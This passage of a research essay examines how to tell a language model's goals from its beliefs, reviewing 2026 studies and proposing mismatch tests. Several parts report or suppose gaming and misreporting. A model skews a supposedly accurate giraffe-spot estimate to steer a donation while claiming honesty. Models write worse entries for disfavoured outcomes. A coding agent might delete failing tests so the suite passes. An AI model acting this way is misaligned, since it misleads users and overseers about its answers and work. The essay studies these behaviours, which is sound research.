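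Another result from the investment study is harder to explain this way. When each supporting argument predicted a 5 percent change in the share price and each opposing one predicted a 15 percent change the other way, most models still reversed fewer than 60 percent of their decisions, although the numbers, taken at face value, clearly favoured the opposing side. The models may have counted arguments instead of weighing them, which would be a habit of judgement rather than a preference for particular companies.

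In a follow-up, *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) changed the leaning by adjusting a single neuron in each of five models. They found a neuron that affected the choice between "buy" and "sell", and added a fixed amount to its output. With the evidence unchanged, larger adjustments moved the models steadily from one decision towards the other. The adjustment also changed which evidence the models emphasised in their explanations and which information they looked for when they could search.

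Park and colleagues call what they adjusted both a "decision prior" and a preference. The neuron might affect the model's estimate of how likely a price rise is, its preference for buying, or how readily it produces the word "buy". Asking for a price forecast at each setting would help distinguish these possibilities. If the forecast changed along with the decision, the neuron would seem to affect a belief; if it didn't, a preference or a tendency to produce the word "buy" would be more likely.

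### Changing what the model is asked to want

To isolate a preference, researchers need to change which outcome the model prefers while keeping the evidence the same. When the scenarios in *OptimismBench* described "you" or "your friend" instead of "a person", estimates from the two models tested moved by less than 2 points. But changing only whose outcome is at stake isn't enough to isolate a preference, because that wording gives a model no reason to prefer a particular answer.

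Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tried to change the motive directly. They repeated, on ten models, four studies of political opinion that had encouraged people either to be accurate or to favour a particular conclusion. One study told some people that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and another exposed people to politicised claims about science. The models' pattern of answers correlated at best moderately with the pattern in people, and often hardly at all.

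This is weak evidence that models lack motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues gave the models no persona in the main experiments, so the models had no party affiliation to justify. Many models also declined to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some of the four comparisons, and they had to exclude Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four.

A better experiment would give the model a definite stake and then reverse it. Suppose a model advises a company that earns a bonus if a cargo ship reaches port by Friday. In a second version, the company instead collects compensation if the ship is late. Both versions contain the same background and ask for the probability that the ship arrives by Friday. The model then reads either a report of good weather or a report of engine trouble. With invented numbers, the shifts in log-odds might be:

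| What the company wants | After the weather report | After the engine report | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship arrives by Friday | +1.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| The ship arrives late | +1.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

The average difference, 0.2, doesn't depend on what the company wants. It could come from a habit of judgement or from the weather report being stronger evidence than the engine report. Half the gap between the two rows is 0.3, and this part does depend on which outcome the company wants. Researchers therefore wouldn't need to match the two reports perfectly, which was the main difficulty in the clinical study.

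The three explanations now make different predictions. So does a preference prior, which scores plans and leaves estimates of the facts alone:

| What the model has | First estimate | Response to good and bad news | When the wanted outcome is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of judgement | may be accurate | uneven | same unevenness |
| An optimistically biased belief | too favourable | even | no change |
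| A preference that distorts its estimates | may be too favourable | larger for welcome news | the unevenness reverses |
| A preference prior | accurate | even | no change |

The model might also argue its client's case without believing it. Researchers could check this by asking for a forecast on behalf of someone who needs an accurate answer, or by rewarding accuracy. A wish that comes from a prompt may also work differently from a goal that comes from training. To study trained goals, researchers could use the two server-room models proposed earlier, one trained to control temperature and the other humidity, and give both models welcome and unwelcome readings of temperature and humidity.

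Even if a model's updates did favor the outcome it wanted, this would show only that wanting the outcome had affected its estimates. A football supporter can overrate her team's chances all season without doing anything to help it win. Updating equally on welcome and unwelcome evidence doesn't rule out a goal either. An adviser who wants the ship in port by Friday has good reason to judge engine trouble accurately, because she needs to know how bad it is to arrange a repair.

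## Testing what a representation makes the model do

An adviser who phones a repair yard shows what she wants more clearly than one who only makes forecasts. Her call fits the second half of Smith's definition, on which a desire that *p* inclines its holder to make *p* true. A model that only answers questions has little chance to act this way, but developers now connect language models to software that lets the models edit files, run programs and send messages. Researchers can watch whether such a system, called an agent, acts on a fact it has just learned.

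### The mismatch test

In a mismatch test, an experimenter shows an agent that *p* is false, gives it a way to make *p* true, and sees whether it acts unprompted. The test has four steps:

1. Give the agent credible evidence that *p* is false.
2. Check that the agent accepts the evidence.
3. Assign it some other task, and leave a means of making *p* true within its reach.
4. Record whether it uses that means, although nobody asked it to.

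The second step matters because an agent that dismisses the evidence, as Fred dismissed the clouds, has no reason to act. Asking the agent directly about *p* could reveal the test, because the question suggests that *p* matters. With a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation up to that point, ask the question in the copy, and let the original continue without it.

One action proves little by itself, so the experimenter also needs some comparisons:

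- **Trials in which *p* is true.** If the agent acts just as often when nothing is wrong, it isn't responding to the mismatch.
- **Trials with a different mismatch** that is as noticeable and as easy to fix. An agent that fixes everything it comes across may have a general goal of leaving things in order, but it has no special goal that *p*.
- **Trials in which the first attempt fails.** If someone has unplugged the fans in the server room, a system with the goal of 20 degrees should open a vent or alert an engineer. A simple rule such as "above 25 degrees, switch on the fans" would only send the same signal again.

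### A coding agent with failing tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to correct the spelling in the documentation for an online shop's software. The agent finds a log from that morning showing that 3 of the project's 40 tests (small programs that check whether the code works) failed because the shop charges sales tax twice. The experimenter asks a copy of the agent what would happen if the tests were run again, and the copy predicts three failures. The original agent corrects the spelling and then, without being asked, fixes the tax calculation.

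This looks like a goal of making the tests pass, but the goal may not come from training. The developer's standing instructions might tell the agent to keep all tests passing. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a model kept re-reading its goal from the prompt, so an instructed goal should disappear if the instruction is removed. The agent might also have reasonably guessed that someone who runs a shop wants it to charge the right tax. Or it might make repairs out of habit, since a repair usually came right after a failure message in its training.

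Further trials can help to distinguish these explanations. All of them leave out the standing instruction:

| Why the agent repaired the code | Nobody mentions the tests | The user wants the failures left alone | The usual repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed a standing instruction | no repair | no repair | no repair |
| It guessed what the user wanted | repair | no repair | tries another way |
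| It has a trained habit | repair | perhaps | repeats the usual repair or gives up |
| It has a trained goal | repair | perhaps | tries another way |

The user in the third column might explain that the failures are an exercise for new staff. An agent with a trained goal could still leave the failures alone, because its training may have given it a stronger goal of doing what users ask.

The agent's actions can also narrow down its goal. If it deletes the three failing tests, all the remaining ones pass, but customers still pay the tax twice. Deleting the tests would fit a goal of getting the tests to pass, but not one of making the code work.

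An agent that repairs nothing may still have the goal. Developers train coding agents to stay within their task, and many users would be annoyed by changes they hadn't requested. The experimenter should therefore look for smaller steps too, such as a note about the failures in the agent's final message.

### From choices to effort

Before running such a test, researchers need some idea of what a model might want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in choices. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and gave each outcome a score, called its utility, that best explained the answers. In the usual version of this method, the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is:

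*P*(*A* over *B*) = Φ(*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>A</sub> and *μ*<sub>B</sub> are the two utilities, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Equal utilities give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 84 percent.

The models' choices formed coherent rankings, and some included preferences the developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This is alarming if such rankings work as goals. But a consistent ranking need not work as a goal, just as a film critic can rank a hundred films consistently without trying to get any of them made.

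Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first obtained rankings from seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four sets of outcomes concerned how many people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species, would be saved, and the fourth consisted of political policies. These rankings were also coherent, and predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back.

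The models then entered a writing competition with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on computer failures, and translations from Chinese. They were told in the prompt that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing which outcomes they would fund, and the majority chose the winner.

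Across 8,400 such pairs, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, not counting ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A failure to find an effect means little if the judges can't recognise better writing or the models can't produce it, so Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways:

| Comparison | Wins for the first (%) | 95% confidence interval |
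|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Told to make a great effort, against no such instruction | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Instructing the models to make an effort clearly improved the writing and lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words. The models' own rankings made almost no difference, with a preferred outcome lengthening the reports by fewer than 2 words, which could easily be chance.

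This is strong evidence that these rankings don't motivate better writing, though the interval doesn't rule out a small effect. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found a similar split earlier in 2026: models' preferences influenced their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. On average, the ratings correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with how well the models then did the tasks, as judged by another model. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average.

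These correlations compare different tasks, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. "Count from 1 to 1 billion" gets a low motivation rating, and no model can finish it. A motivation rating may therefore be partly a forecast of how well the model will do, which would make it a belief. Consistent with this, ratings of mastery and fear were closely related to ratings of motivation. In the choice experiment, the researchers stopped each model once it had chosen, so the choices don't show whether it would have worked harder on the task it chose.

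Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence before the task while keeping the task itself the same. Encouragements, such as a promise of $1,000, raised the motivation ratings but had mixed effects on the work. Telling a model that its effort was pointless or meaningless reliably made the work worse. The worse work could reflect a loss of motivation, but "there is no point in trying hard" is also very close to an instruction not to try.

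### Objections to the writing competition

The models were able to write better entries than they did under the ordinary prompt, since telling them to make an effort improved the results. In a further comparison, entries written for a preferred outcome did no better than those written under the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6 percent of the time. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

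This objection is stronger for other kinds of work. The researchers had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where even strong urging didn't raise the scores. A model that always does its best on such problems can't reveal a preference by trying harder. It is therefore more useful to record whether the coding agent repairs the tests at all than how well it repairs them.

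Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, since a competition in which a good translation saves a thousand lives is not very realistic. Ackerman has replied that suspicion seldom appeared in the models' written reasoning, and that harmful outcomes affected the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt.

The second reply is only partly convincing. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, such as research on biological weapons aimed at an ethnic group. Mentioning such research might disrupt a model's writing even if the model doesn't expect any weapons to result, just as a person might hesitate to sign away her soul in a contract she knows is a joke. The study would have been closer to a mismatch test if the researchers had asked copies of the models how likely the sponsor was to pay.

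Still, the results for harmful outcomes show that the consequences of a model's work can affect the work. A worse essay makes the weapons programme less likely to be funded, so the model behaves as if it had a goal of preventing the programme. The models may have strong aversions but be unaffected by differences between mostly good outcomes. In the main comparison, the only hint of an effect was that a model seemed to write worse for policies it ranked very low, and there was no such hint for policies it ranked high.

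### An estimate that works as a lever

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects of this kind in several leading models. In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate estimate possible of how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate a donation to a bad one. A second version reverses the rule.

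Most models gave different estimates under the two rules. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40 million or less. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, along with repeated assurances that it was being honest.

In this experiment, the model's estimate is also an action, because it determines where the money goes. The estimates change when the rule changes, which suggests that the model uses them partly to bring about the good donation. Someone who saw only the final number might conclude instead that the model believed giraffes have few spots. An answer worded as a statement of fact can therefore have the direction of fit of a goal.

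Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is close to a mismatch test, because the recipient doesn't yet have the money and the agent can change that. The finding also suggests that the writing competition result may not hold for every kind of work.

Several differences could explain why values showed up in the giraffe experiment but not in the competition. The giraffe experiment contrasted a good cause with a bad one, while most of the outcomes in the competition involved saving somebody. Changing a number also affects the result more directly than writing a slightly better essay. Finally, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

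The models may also have been trying to please the user. One Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the good cause to get the money, and it may have been acting on that guess, like the coding agent that guesses what a shop owner wants. The request for an accurate estimate makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue these values in other situations.

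### Beliefs also drive action

Researchers can look for a representation that predicts a model's choices, then alter it to see whether the choices change. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* applies this method to Google's Gemma-3-27B. The researchers used the model's choices between pairs of tasks to assign a utility to each of 10,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations as it read each task on its own.

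The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks. The correlation was still 0.82 for topics left out of the probe's training, compared with 0.35 for predictions based on a separate program's summary of the text. This suggests that the probe was not just recognising mathematics problems, which the model favours. The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. After the instruction "You hate cheese", the model avoided tasks about cheese and the probe's scores for them fell, even when the task was a mathematics problem that mentioned cheese.

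Researchers tested whether this representation affects choices by strengthening it while the model read one task and weakening it while the model read the other. Across 300 pairs in which the model had no firm favourite, this shifted the probability of choosing the first task by about 17 percent. The same adjustment in a random direction had almost no effect. Much stronger adjustments made the model incoherent. So the representation seems to influence the choice somewhat, but other things must matter as well.

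An effect on behaviour is not enough to show that a representation is a preference, because beliefs also affect behaviour. Fred would take his umbrella if someone convinced him that it was going to rain. Similarly, a model might pick a task because it expects to do it well.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect of beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave two models, from the Llama and Gemma families, claims such as that the capital of France is New York, then asked what the capital is. The models reasoned before answering. The researchers translated the models' internal numbers into text to see where "Paris" or "New York" was present. They then took a representation of the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning.

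This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50 percent by chance. A case counted as a success if the balance moved that way at all, even if the final answer stayed the same. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the final answer the model's "action", so the study doesn't show that the models would have done anything further about Paris. Changing a belief-like state can still change a model's output, as the study shows, and an action test has to allow for this.

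One way to tell whether a representation is a belief or a goal is to strengthen it and see in which direction the model's behavior changes. Suppose the coding agent tends to repair failing tests, and researchers strengthen a representation whose content is "the tests pass". If the representation is a belief, the agent should repair less, because it now believes the tests pass. If it is a goal, the agent should repair more. Likewise, in the server room, raising the estimated temperature speeds up the fans, while raising the target temperature slows them down.

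This comparison works only in a system that already acts on the mismatch, because strengthening an agent's belief can't make it repair less if it never repairs anything. Researchers would also have to find the right representation, which is difficult because adding one that translates into "the tests pass" might only make the model more likely to write those words.

### Preferences that change with the wording

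The instruction about cheese changed the model's choices immediately, so a single sentence can change a preference-like state. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) changed models' apparent preferences without telling them to like or dislike anything.

The models played the dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of a pot of money. If the second player accepts, they divide the pot accordingly, and if he refuses, the first player keeps everything. A selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot.

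Cook and colleagues then described the same game as currency trading. A trader could offer a position worth $100,000 at a discount, and would keep its full value if the buyer refused. A 40 percent discount divides the money in the same way as an offer of 40 percent of the pot, yet the offers moved towards zero. The model's role also affected the offers. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised the first player, but offered around 45 percent when it played as that player.

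The models' apparent concern for fairness may have persisted in the currency version. A person who shares her lunch with a colleague doesn't usually give discounts to a bank, but that doesn't mean she has stopped caring about fairness. The models may also have recognised the original game, since some mentioned published research on such games when explaining their offers. An even split might therefore partly reflect training data about how people play.

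The preferences models reveal also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered one-off questions designed to reveal preferences than when they played strategic games. An experimenter who finds no corrective action in one setting should therefore try other descriptions of the same mismatch before concluding that the model has no goal.

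### Combining the tests

A counterevidence test and a mismatch test together can separate states that neither can separate alone. In clear cases, one would expect the following, with *p* standing for a claim such as "the tests pass":

| What the system has | After one good report against *p* | After many independent reports | With a means of making *p* true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak belief that *p* | gives up *p* | gives up *p* | does nothing |
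| A confident belief that *p* | keeps *p* | gives up *p* | does nothing |
| An optimistic prior that *p* | keeps *p* | keeps *p* | makes *p* true |
| A separate preference for *p* | gives up *p* | gives up *p* | makes *p* true |

The table assumes that a system with only a belief has no other goal that making *p* true would serve. Another column could compare responses to welcome and unwelcome reports, but a preference doesn't necessarily distort a system's estimates.

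The mismatch test can miss the case in the third row. A system with an optimistic prior never concedes that *p* is false, so an experimenter who discards every trial without a concession would discard exactly the systems whose goals resist evidence. It would be better to run every trial, check separately whether the system can report what the evidence shows, and compare how often it acts with and without a concession.

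Bayes' rule shows how much each result is worth. Assume that 5 percent of the representations under study are goals. Assume also that 90 percent of goals resist counterevidence, as do 60 percent of other states, because researchers would mostly test claims that the model is confident about. The chance that a resistant representation is a goal is then:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.07

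Finding resistance has raised the chance only from 5 to about 7 percent. Now assume that unprompted corrective action follows in 80 percent of cases where the representation is a goal and 5 percent of cases where it is something else:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46

A single positive mismatch test thus raises the chance to about 46 percent. All these figures are assumptions, and tests on models with implanted facts and goals could replace them with measured values.

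The first result depends heavily on how a network stores its goals. If most goals were separate preferences and only 30 percent of them resisted counterevidence, finding resistance would lower the chance of a goal from 5 to about 3 percent. The second result depends more on the controls. If habits, leftover instructions and guesses about the user's wishes led to corrective action in 20 percent of the cases without a goal, finding corrective action would raise the chance of a goal to only about 17 percent. If careful controls reduced that rate to 1 percent, the chance would rise to about 81 percent.
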